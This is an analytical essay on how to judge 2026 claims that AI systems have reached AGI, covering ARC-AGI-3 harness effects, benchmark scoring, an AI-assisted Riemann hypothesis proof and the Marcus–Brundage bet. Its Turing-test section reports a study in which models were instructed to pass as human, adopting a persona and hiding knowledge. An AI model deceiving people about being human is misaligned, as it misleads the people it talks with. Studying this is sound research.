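Chen and his co-authors think a system can learn slowly and still be AGI. Critics had objected that children learn a concept from a few examples while language models need vast amounts of data. In a passage quoted on Daily Nous, they reply that a chess master who took ten years to reach that level plays just as well as one who took one year.

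Elisa Freschi objected there that the comparison hides the size of the gap. Infants learn a language from very little speech, whereas a model needs billions of pieces of data before it can form a sentence. She thinks the easiest explanation is that a baby recognises a pattern, while a model learns through the sheer quantity of data. David Duffy accepted the gap but asked whether it means the two processes can't be compared at all, and Joshua Harris answered that it is at least strong evidence of that.

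The academics are right about chess, whose rules stay the same. But if both players took up a new game and learned at their old rates, the slower one would be nine years behind, and an employer who needed somebody to play it next winter would care a great deal. Their reply applies to the skills a model already has and leaves open whether it can learn new ones.

Freschi's objection also has a gap, because it is about training, and slow training doesn't prove that the finished model learns slowly. A model that needed billions of words to learn English may still pick up the rules of a game from a few dozen moves, because it can draw on what it learned from those words. The only way to find out how fast the model learns is to give it something unfamiliar and measure how much experience it needs.

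### Where a lesson can be stored

"Learning" covers several things that current systems do to very different degrees. On Monday a manager tells an AI agent in a lettings office that the landlord of flat 6 won't accept pets. The agent could keep hold of this in three ways:

- **Learning within a session.** The instruction stays in the text that the model is working from, so the model applies it for the rest of the conversation. Current models can do this, with difficulty when the conversation gets very long.
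- **Notes in the harness.** Software saves the instruction to a file and puts it in front of the model again on Tuesday. Current agents can do this too, and how well it works depends on what they write down and whether they find it again.
- **Lasting change in the model.** The numbers inside the network change, so the model acts on the lesson without any note. As Tom's Guide explains, today's models don't automatically update their underlying knowledge when they meet something new. Engineers can retrain a model, but then the company is doing the teaching, on its own schedule.

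Notes work well for facts like the rule about pets, but less well for skills people gain through practice. After a year the bookkeeper can tell at a glance that an invoice looks wrong, but she might struggle to write down how. Notes can also outgrow the amount of text a model can work from at once, which was 175,000 tokens in a recent OpenAI test. An agent that added 2,000 words of notes every working day would fill that space in about 13 weeks, if three words take up four tokens. After that it would have to condense its notes or search them, and it might fail to search for the one it needed.

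On the other hand, the lettings company could copy a file of notes to a thousand other agents overnight, which no one can do with a human memory.

Hassabis thinks current models fall short of AGI partly because they lack continual learning, the ability to keep learning from experience. He also points to weaknesses in memory, reasoning and consistency. A good capability test would check for those without any special rule, but it would miss a lack of continual learning if every task ended the same day.

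The Hendrycks score covers learning after training, and GPT-5 scored zero on long-term memory storage. That 2025 result can't be assumed to hold for Astra, but Forrester found that Astra also lost what it had learned when a run ended.

A definition of AGI doesn't have to require that the network's weights change, since that is a fact about process. If an agent with a good filing system learned a new job as well as the bookkeeper does, it would have the capability. But the definition does need to include some tasks in which a lesson learned in January affects performance in June.

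### Games without instructions

The ARC-AGI tests are the most direct attempt to measure how well a machine learns something new. The first two versions were sets of coloured-grid puzzles meant to be easy for people. For each puzzle, a system studied a few examples and produced an answer. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), two people scored 97 and 98 per cent on the first version's private puzzles. In the second version, each puzzle was solved by at least two members of the public with no special training.

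On 25 March 2026, ARC Prize announced ARC-AGI-3, a set of simple turn-based games that come without instructions. A player has to experiment to learn how each game works, guess what counts as winning, and plan how to win. The games assume only the most basic knowledge, so having read a great deal should be little help. ARC Prize tests models on "semi-private" games that it doesn't publish, and requires the models' makers not to retain the data, to keep models from practising on the answers. It admits that some information could leak over time. AI companies are among its donors, but it says they get no access to the private games and no influence over the testing.

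Before the launch, about 500 members of the public played the games. For each level, ARC Prize took the median number of actions among the people who finished it and used that as the human baseline. The score for a level depends on the square of the ratio between the baseline and the machine's own number of actions:

$$\text{level score} = \left(\frac{\text{human baseline}}{\text{machine's actions}}\right)^2$$

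If the baseline is 20 actions, a machine that takes 25 scores 64 per cent for the level, one that takes 40 scores 25 per cent, and one that takes 200 scores 1 per cent. A machine could therefore finish every level and still score close to zero, but a very low score mostly means that the model never worked the games out. ARC Prize had expected models to solve games with far more trial and error than people need, but found that once a leading model works out how a game behaves, it generally plays about as efficiently as a person.

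People often quote ARC Prize's statement that humans can solve 100 per cent of the games. It means that each game can be solved by some people, but a typical person scores lower. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the game records that the average tester scored 48 per cent. OpenAI has an interest in a low human figure, and the estimate is for the public games, which ARC Prize considers harder than the semi-private ones. But an average well below 100 per cent is to be expected, because the baseline leaves out everyone who gave up.

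### From half a per cent to nearly full marks

At the launch in March, the best model scored about 0.5 per cent. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 0.4 per cent. By July Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had reached 30.16 per cent. In September ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses, and it scored 62.7 per cent in one and 99.9 per cent in the other.

The Standard harness gives every company's model the same plain interface. The model can keep notes until the game ends, but it loses the rest of its reasoning before the next move. The Provider Adapter harness uses memory features designed by the model's maker. For Astra, it preserves the private reasoning between moves and, when the record gets too long, replaces the older part with a condensed version, a process OpenAI calls compaction.

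ARC Prize also varied the reasoning effort, a setting for how much a model works through before it acts. These are some of the results, with the cost of each run to the nearest thousand dollars:

| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
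| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

Small differences in the table mean little, because ARC Prize's policy is to use a single run rather than an average, but the difference between the columns is too large to dismiss for that reason. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that Astra with reasoning switched off in the adapter beat Astra at maximum effort in the Standard harness by 34 points. TNW also corrects its own earlier comparison between Astra's 99.9 per cent and the 7.8 per cent of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, so the fair comparison is with Astra's 62.7 per cent in that harness.

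OpenAI had found the cause in July, when it investigated why Sol played so badly. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after each action, so Sol had to work out the game again at every move. The harness also dropped the oldest moves once the record passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and added compaction, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and it produced about a sixth as much text. OpenAI ran this experiment on its own model, but ARC Prize's later results for Astra fit it well.

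### Whether memory in the harness belongs to the system

OpenAI argues that these settings are part of the product. It trains its models to work with access to their earlier reasoning, and it uses the same settings in ChatGPT and in Codex, its programming agent. ARC Prize holds that a future AGI should be able to solve the games in the Standard harness, which also lets ARC Prize compare different companies' models on equal terms.

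OpenAI has the better case if the claim is about an agent. The adapter is specific to OpenAI's models, not to these games, so its engineers weren't solving the games for Astra. The human testers also kept their train of thought from one move to the next. The Standard harness doesn't let a model do that and lets it keep only written notes, which the testers didn't have. The right figure is 62.7 per cent if the claim is about a model that must rely on the notes it chooses to write.

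Astra took good notes. It invented a shorthand for each game, such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1" for the order in which to move parts of a mechanism. Even with these notes it scored no higher than 62.7 per cent, so much of what it needed to remember was apparently missing from them.

ARC Prize also ran Astra in a third arrangement, PRO-LONG, a harness that goes further by letting a model write and run its own programs. In a maze game with guards, Astra wrote one program to find a route, another for combat and a third to predict where the patrols would move, then checked its predictions against what happened. Astra deserves the credit for those programs because nobody wrote them in advance. But the human testers had no computer to program, so the results are weaker evidence of how Astra compares with people.

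The developers of Strands Agents, an open-source harness, report that Opus 5 scored 99.95 per cent with the harness, compared with its official score of 30.16 per cent. They ran the test themselves, and ARC Prize doesn't release its semi-private games, so the figure presumably comes from the public ones. If the result holds up, Opus 5 could already work out nearly all of those games given a better memory, and part of the apparent leap from July to September came from a change in harness.

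### Why a full score is not proof

In the adapter at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average. Under a capability-only definition, this is strong evidence that Astra can learn the rules of an unfamiliar game at least as quickly as people do. It also counts against the claim that language models can't learn from a little experience.

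The score doesn't fully establish the efficiency Chollet had in mind, because it counts only the actions taken during the game and leaves out Astra's training and the cost of running it. ARC Prize paid testers about $12.78 for each game they attempted, plus $5 for each one they finished, so the $18,817 spent on Astra's best run would have paid for roughly 1,050 to 1,470 human attempts.

ARC Prize doesn't claim that Astra is AGI. The games are small, respond the same way every time and have fixed goals, whereas the bookkeeper's clients change their minds. Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales told Information Age, an Australian technology magazine, that the test covers "fluid intelligence and adaptive efficiency" and leaves out many other parts of human intelligence. He said he would be amazed if there were no trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. When ARC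 Prize released the games, no model could score one per cent, and it said then that a full score would not be proof of AGI. Brockman, who launched Astra with talk of an "AGI era", would therefore have little reason to suspect the testers of raising the standard after a machine had met it.

The newest result adds little. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) dates the release of Astra's successor to 17 November, and TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reports that it was the first model to score 100 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize confirmed. TecStudio doesn't name the harness, so the improvement since September could be a tenth of a point (in the Provider Adapter) or 37 points (in the Standard harness). The article also relays users' complaints that on long tasks the model stops to ask strange questions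 and repeats steps in a loop.

Neither harness tests whether a system still knows anything a month later, since a model's notes last only as long as the game. Most people would remember at least what the buttons do after five months, and ARC Prize could use the games it already has to test whether a system also retains what it learned. It could let a system play one game in January, give it a harder version in June, and see whether it needs fewer actions than a system that has never played.

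## Reading test results as evidence for or against the claim

A full score on ARC-AGI-3 is not evidence of lasting memory, though it is easy to misread that way, as other scores are in their own ways. IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?* gives the example of Clever Hans, a horse who seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to people's nonverbal cues. A test taker can also look stupid only because the procedure is unfamiliar.

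Six questions, taken in order, catch most mistakes of both kinds. Each comes with a real case in which a reader could go wrong:

1. Which system took the test? OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the model's launch page, gives it 99.9 per cent on ARC-AGI-3. Without OpenAI's own memory features, Astra got only 62.7 per cent.
2. Who ran the test? Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, complained that enthusiasts had tried the model before its release and sceptics hadn't, so the first impressions came from people inclined to like it.
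3. Could the system have seen the tasks in training? OpenAI's o1-mini did much worse when researchers altered well-known competition problems.
4. Does partial success count? Scores of 20.6 and 72.6 per cent on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, look like evidence of huge progress, but they come from different ways of marking.
5. Which people is the system compared with? The figure of 100 per cent for humans on ARC-AGI-3 isn't a typical person's score.
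6. How much of the claimed breadth did anyone sample? Alexandr Wang of Meta argued from a single mathematical proof that AI had surpassed the intellectual difficulty of nearly every major field.

### A test the companies didn't set

Harvard Gazette's *When you do the math, humans still rule* (2026) describes First Proof, a test that 11 mathematicians designed to be independent of both AI companies and training data. They collected ten research problems that they had recently solved but not published, and encrypted the solutions so that no model could have been trained on them. They released the problems on 5 February 2026 and planned to reveal the solutions on 13 February. Experts would then compare the AI-generated proofs with the human ones.

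Mohammed Abouzaid of Stanford, who started First Proof, said that companies' demonstrations didn't match his experience as a mathematician. He said companies prefer results that a computer can grade and often recast research questions to suit their technology. A model can do well on the recast question without being able to do the research.

Even with secret answers, a company's own mathematicians could have spent those eight days helping its model, so an entry would need a record of who did what. The test was also limited to ten mathematics problems with short answers, each no more than about five pages.

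The conclusions people drew at the time soon became outdated. Lauren Williams of Harvard, one of the organisers, said that AI was "not so good at making a creative leap", though she added that its abilities were constantly improving. Nine months later, mathematicians were checking an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

### Partial credit on OSWorld

The AGI Society lists 72.6 per cent on OSWorld 2.0 among OpenAI's reported results for Astra. That score includes partial credit for the parts of a task an agent gets right. The 20.6 per cent figure counts only tasks that an agent completed in full.

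Suppose an agent filing an expense claim finds the receipts, enters the amounts and attaches the files, but doesn't press "submit", so the employee isn't reimbursed. The agent might earn three-quarters of the marks with partial credit, but it earns none if only full completion counts.

A single agent could even earn both scores in the same run. If it finished 20.6 per cent of the tasks and averaged 65.5 per cent of the marks on the rest, its score with partial credit would be

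$$0.206 \times 1 + 0.794 \times 0.655 \approx 0.726$$

So the 52-point difference between the figures needn't reflect any progress. A score of 72.6 per cent with partial credit means only that the agent completed at most 72.6 per cent of the tasks, and it might have completed far fewer. Partial credit helps engineers distinguish near misses from hopeless attempts, but anyone claiming that an agent can do office work on its own should quote the share of tasks it finished.

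### Five minutes of conversation

The finding that GPT-4.5 passed as human 73 per cent of the time comes from *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025), a careful experiment with 126 psychology undergraduates and 158 online workers. (Benjamin Bergen is a different person from Leon Bergen, who co-wrote the Nature Comment.) In each game, an interrogator exchanged typed messages with a person and a machine at the same time, for up to five minutes, and then decided which was the person. Jones and Bergen registered their hypotheses in advance and analysed 1,023 games.

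The researchers gave some of the models only background information and brief instructions to convince the interrogator that they were human. Others also had to play an introverted 19-year-old who likes internet culture, doesn't know much about the world, usually replies in fewer than five words and never ends a sentence with a full stop.

| System | Instructions | Judged to be the human |
|---|---|---|
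| GPT-4.5 | With persona | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | With persona | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | Without persona | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 | Without persona | 36% |
| ELIZA | Fixed rules from the 1960s | 23% |
| GPT-4o | Without persona | 21% |

ELIZA was the control. If the interrogators had been guessing, they would have picked it as the human about half the time. They did so only 23 per cent of the time, which shows that they could usually tell a person from a crude machine. Jones and Bergen had picked the persona after trying five sets of instructions and seven models, so the combination they chose might have done well by luck. But they ran the main trial on new participants and got similar results from both groups.

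The persona instructions doubled GPT-4.5's score without changing its knowledge or reasoning ability. Jones and Bergen argue that superficial tricks can't fully explain its success, because the machine had to seem more human than a real person in the same game. This argument would be more convincing if the interrogators had usually tested the players' abilities, but they made small talk in 61 per cent of games and asked about knowledge or reasoning in only 12 per cent. The most common reasons they gave for their verdicts were about style, and some judged ELIZA to be human because they didn't think an AI would be so rude.

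In Jones and Bergen's Turing tests, not knowing something was one of the best signs that a player was human. A machine with the general knowledge that most definitions of AGI require would therefore have to hide that knowledge to pass. Jones and Bergen conclude that the Turing test measures humanlikeness and isn't a direct test of intelligence.

The trial is good evidence that a suitably instructed model can replace a stranger in a short chat. It provides little evidence about longer conversations, since the median game had eight messages and lasted 4.2 minutes. Jones and Bergen suggest longer games, expert interrogators and rewards for correct answers, any of which might make the machine easier to detect.

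### Tests of AGI that nobody ran on Astra

On 10 September 2026 the AGI Society compared Astra's results with tests that researchers have proposed for general intelligence over several decades. It found no generally accepted test among them. The proposals include:

- the imitation game
- the Lovelace Test, in which a machine has to originate something that its designers can't explain by its design
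- Wozniak's coffee test and the Robot Student Test
- the Nilsson Employment Test, which is about doing the jobs that people are paid to do
- the Anytime Universal Intelligence Test, which generates interactive environments automatically and suits agents of different speeds and levels of intelligence

For the imitation game and the Lovelace Test, the AGI Society could cite only evidence from earlier GPT models. A newer model will often do at least as well as an older one, but Jones and Bergen's results show that a pass can depend heavily on the instructions, so we can't tell from GPT-4.5's score how Astra would do.

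The AGI Society also says that nobody has directly evaluated Astra on some of the other abilities researchers have proposed as parts of general intelligence. None of the results it lists amounts to taking a university degree or holding a job for a year. These gaps weaken the claim that Astra has the untested abilities, but they aren't evidence that it lacks them.

A modest set of tests can miss a substantial weakness. Suppose a system fails at one in ten kinds of task. If an examiner picks 20 kinds at random, the chance that the system passes all of them is $0.9^{20}$, or about 12 per cent. In practice, examiners tend to pick tasks that they can present on a screen and score easily, rather than picking at random, so they could run hundreds of tests and still miss a weakness in other kinds of task.

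In Information Age's *OpenAI says the AGI era is here* (2026), Toby Walsh says there will probably never be a single test for AGI because it is "general". The claim that existing systems are AGI can still be tested, because a varied set of tests can reveal a system's weaknesses.

### The ten tasks of Marcus and Brundage

When Huang declared that AGI had arrived, Marcus answered with the ten tasks from his bet with Miles Brundage. Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, expected ordinary adults to manage four of the tasks and experts to manage two, and thought the other four would stretch the most proficient humans. Taken in the order of their list, the tasks are:

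- For ordinary adults: follow a new film and explain its plot and characters; do the same for a new novel; write short biographies and obituaries without inventing facts; and learn the basics of almost any new video game within hours, then solve original puzzles in it.
- For experts: write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases, and reliably produce bug-free programs of more than 10,000 lines from a plain description.
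- For the most proficient: write Pulitzer-calibre books, write Oscar-calibre screenplays and make Nobel-calibre discoveries, all with little or no human involvement; and convert proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check.

Brundage wins if AI can do eight of the ten tasks by the end of 2027. A system that did everything on the first two lines would have completed only six, so it would still need two of the tasks that are hard even for the best humans. Even the first line is harder than it looks, because Marcus and Brundage later specified that the obituaries must be as good as those in the New York Times.

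Forrester complains that several of the tasks look more like superintelligence than AGI. This is a fair objection to using the list as a definition, but the two men agreed only that eight successes would be strong evidence of generality, not that seven would be evidence against it. A system could be general and still fail some of the tasks, just as a person can be fit without having won an Olympic marathon.

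Forrester also accuses Marcus of helping to develop one definition of AGI and then shifting the debate to these tasks. But the bet dates from 30 December 2024, before *A Definition of AGI* came out, so Marcus can't have invented the harder standard in response to Astra. Forrester's own standard has the opposite weakness, because the first stage of what it calls AGI only has to work effectively "within a specific domain under close supervision". "General" was originally meant to exclude systems confined to one domain.

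The bet is lenient about tailoring. Marcus and Brundage allow some for each task, and suggest a limit of about $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of effort. They rule out ten completely separate systems, but an agent that needs ten person-weeks of engineering before it can write a legal brief is less general than one that can start when asked.

On 6 September Marcus estimated that Astra might meet one or two of the ten tasks, according to Diario TI's *Jensen Huang afirma que Astra de OpenAI marca la llegada* (2026). Marcus has a stake in the bet, which a panel of judges will decide. Astra's success at ARC-AGI-3 is some evidence that it could pass the video-game task, though small turn-based puzzles cover far less than "almost any" video game. The November mathematics result is some evidence that a system could pass the proof-conversion task, but that task requires converting 20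 papers out of 20, from different areas of mathematics, and one large success doesn't show that a system could do that.

### Exams and work

OpenAI reports that Astra scored 97.6 per cent on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems. It scored lower on two tests that are closer to work at a computer, with 57.9 per cent on Terminal-Bench 4.0 and 41.4 per cent on AutomationBench. But it also scored only 57.2 per cent on Humanity's Last Exam, with tools, so it doesn't do equally well on all exams. Percentages from different tests don't share a scale, so these scores don't by themselves show that Astra is worse at work than at exams. If skilled people averaged 30 per cent on AutomationBench, for example, 41.4 per cent would be an excellent score.

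Exams differ from work in ways that give better reasons to expect a gap. An exam question usually contains the information the candidate needs, and somebody has already decided what counts as a right answer. At work, a bookkeeper has to notice that an invoice is missing, decide whether it matters and ask the right person about it. On the day OpenAI launched Astra, Marcus predicted that it would do best where somebody can verify the answers and would have many problems with open-ended real-world tasks.

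Later models have fit this prediction so far. GPT-6.2 Astra got a full score on ARC-AGI-3, but none of the models Epoch AI tried on its own work met its standard for an employee. GDPval, OpenAI's occupational test, would add evidence from many more kinds of work, but OpenAI published no score for Astra at launch.

### The Riemann hypothesis

People have exaggerated the significance of 2026's most impressive result, a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, more than that of any other. Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced the proof on 20 November, and it prompted Musk's claim of superintelligence. Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859 that, apart from some well-understood exceptions, all the points where a certain function equals zero lie on one line. If this is true, mathematicians would know how far the number of primes can stray from their estimates.

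Alpöge posted a four-page note instead of an ordinary paper, with a link to about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. The main risk with such a proof is that the computer has verified the wrong statement. Before the checks were complete, the Oxford mathematician James Maynard put the chance that the proof was correct at 98 to 99 per cent, according to *Century-old maths riddle on prime numbers 'solved' with AI, claims Anthropic mathematician* (2026). He cautioned that somebody still had to confirm that it proved the intended hypothesis.

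Checkers quickly confirmed the proof. International Business Times Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that on 21 November the Lean FRO and the Mathlib Initiative, two organisations behind Lean and its mathematical library, certified the statement and the proof. Two independent tools had matched Alpöge's theorem to the library's statement of the hypothesis. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) adds that the checkers compiled all 175,187 files, found no extra unproved assumptions and ran several independently written checking programs. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo repeated the checks and found no errors. Inc. Russia reports that Andrew Sutherland of MIT had also successfully completed his own tests by 27 November.

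So the classical Riemann hypothesis has almost certainly been proved. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* points out that an error could survive only if all the checking programs had unnoticed bugs. Alpöge also claims a generalised version of the hypothesis, which the certificate of 21 November didn't cover. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a $1 million prize, hasn't recognised the solution. Its rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians, so the delay isn't evidence of a mistake.

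### What Alpöge contributed

Lean can verify a proof but can't show who thought of it. Outsiders depend mostly on Alpöge's own account for that, and thezvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* quotes it at length. Alpöge says he had the idea of combining two approaches that worked in a simpler "toy" setting, and that he guided the search to a similar setting for the real problem. Claude then supplied ideas that astonished him. For a weighted count of the primes up to a number X, for instance, Claude suggested a chain of √X constructions called theta lifts, which would be a thousand of them if X is a million.

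The work took about six weeks. "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line," Alpöge wrote, and he admits he doesn't yet understand the whole argument. The number theorist Brian Conrad criticised him for releasing a proof he didn't fully understand. But Alpöge's admission is some evidence of how much Claude contributed, because he can't have devised the parts he can't follow.

He has a stake in this account, because his employer went public that same week and a story in which Claude did most of the work helps to sell Claude. But mathematicians usually want credit for their own ideas, and he gave Claude much of it. Saved records of the sessions would be better evidence than his recollections, since they would show who made each suggestion.

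The proof probably belongs in the top tier of evidence that Chen and his co-authors describe, revolutionary scientific breakthroughs, if that tier can include a person working with a machine. Nobody has shown that Claude could have done it alone, or with an average mathematician choosing the direction. "Superhuman" also does not have to mean that no human could have done it. Alessandro Masullo, who worked for nearly 12 years without AI, released his own incomplete proof on the same day. He says it still has problems, but Conrad, his former supervisor, considers it credible. If Masullo succeeds, Claude's advantage will have been mainly speed.

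Other results came before the proof. On 6 October OpenAI announced that one of its models had proved the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, an important step towards proving the full hypothesis. In Hindustan Times' *AI may have solved the most important problem in mathematics* (2026), Jonathan Keating of Oxford calls that result a "colossal shock" and the full proof "several orders of magnitude more shocking". On 20 November Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the flow of fluids. Their solution was stronger than the one OpenAI had released in September.

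Results in physics are harder to judge, because a computer can check the algebra in a paper but only observation can establish whether the theory describes the world. Inc. Russia reports that Venkatesa Chandrasekaran worked with Astra on an 83-page paper about quantising gravity, and that Nathaniel Craig used Astra to find a new way to describe the Standard Model of particle physics on a lattice. Other physicists are still discussing the gravity paper, and Craig says his approach needs more research.

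### From one theorem to every field

In Hindustan Times' *Meta’s AI chief talks about superintelligence, even as Muse models trail rivals*, Wang argues that no human achievement matches proving the Riemann hypothesis in intellectual power, so models that can prove it are intelligent enough for nearly anything else.

This would follow if all mental tasks lay on one scale of difficulty, so that anything able to do the hardest could do the rest. That assumption is roughly reasonable for people, though a great mathematician may still be hopeless at running a meeting. It has failed repeatedly for machines. Understanding AI suggests that a model might solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding.

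The wedding is harder in a way unrelated to raw intelligence, because a model can't repeatedly test seating plans to find out which ones cause arguments. In a proof, Lean quickly checks whether each step is valid, so the model can try thousands of ideas and keep the ones that work. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about dangerous AI and considers the proof an alarming sign, expects the same methods to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test". If he is right, the proof is evidence about a large class of tasks, including much of programming, but only weak evidence about tasks outside it.

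Shane Legg, who suggested the term "artificial general intelligence", also seems to see the recent results as progress towards AGI rather than its arrival. Inc. Russia reports that, around the time of the November results, he raised his estimate of the chance of AGI by 2028 from 50 to 65 per cent.

### Several systems and one claim

The successes of 2025 and 2026 belong to different systems, so anyone who adds them up is describing a system that nobody has tested. GPT-4.5 passed as human, Astra learned the ARC-AGI-3 games, and an internal version of Claude worked on the Riemann hypothesis. Astra also formalised and verified OpenAI's September proof about Navier–Stokes, but didn't devise it.

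One of the newer models may well be able to do everything on that list. Companies build these models by similar methods, and an internal version of Claude can presumably hold a conversation. But until somebody tests that model on all the tasks, its success at one task is only indirect evidence about the others.

A company could also connect several models to a program that sends each task to the best one. The combination would count as a single system under a capability-only definition, but it would have to be tested as a whole rather than credited with the scores of its separate models. Suppose the program picks the right model 90 per cent of the time, that model succeeds 90 per cent of the time, and the wrong model always fails. The combined system then succeeds at 81 per cent of tasks. If a job needs three models in turn, and the chances of success at each step are independent, the system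 completes it about 53 per cent of the time.
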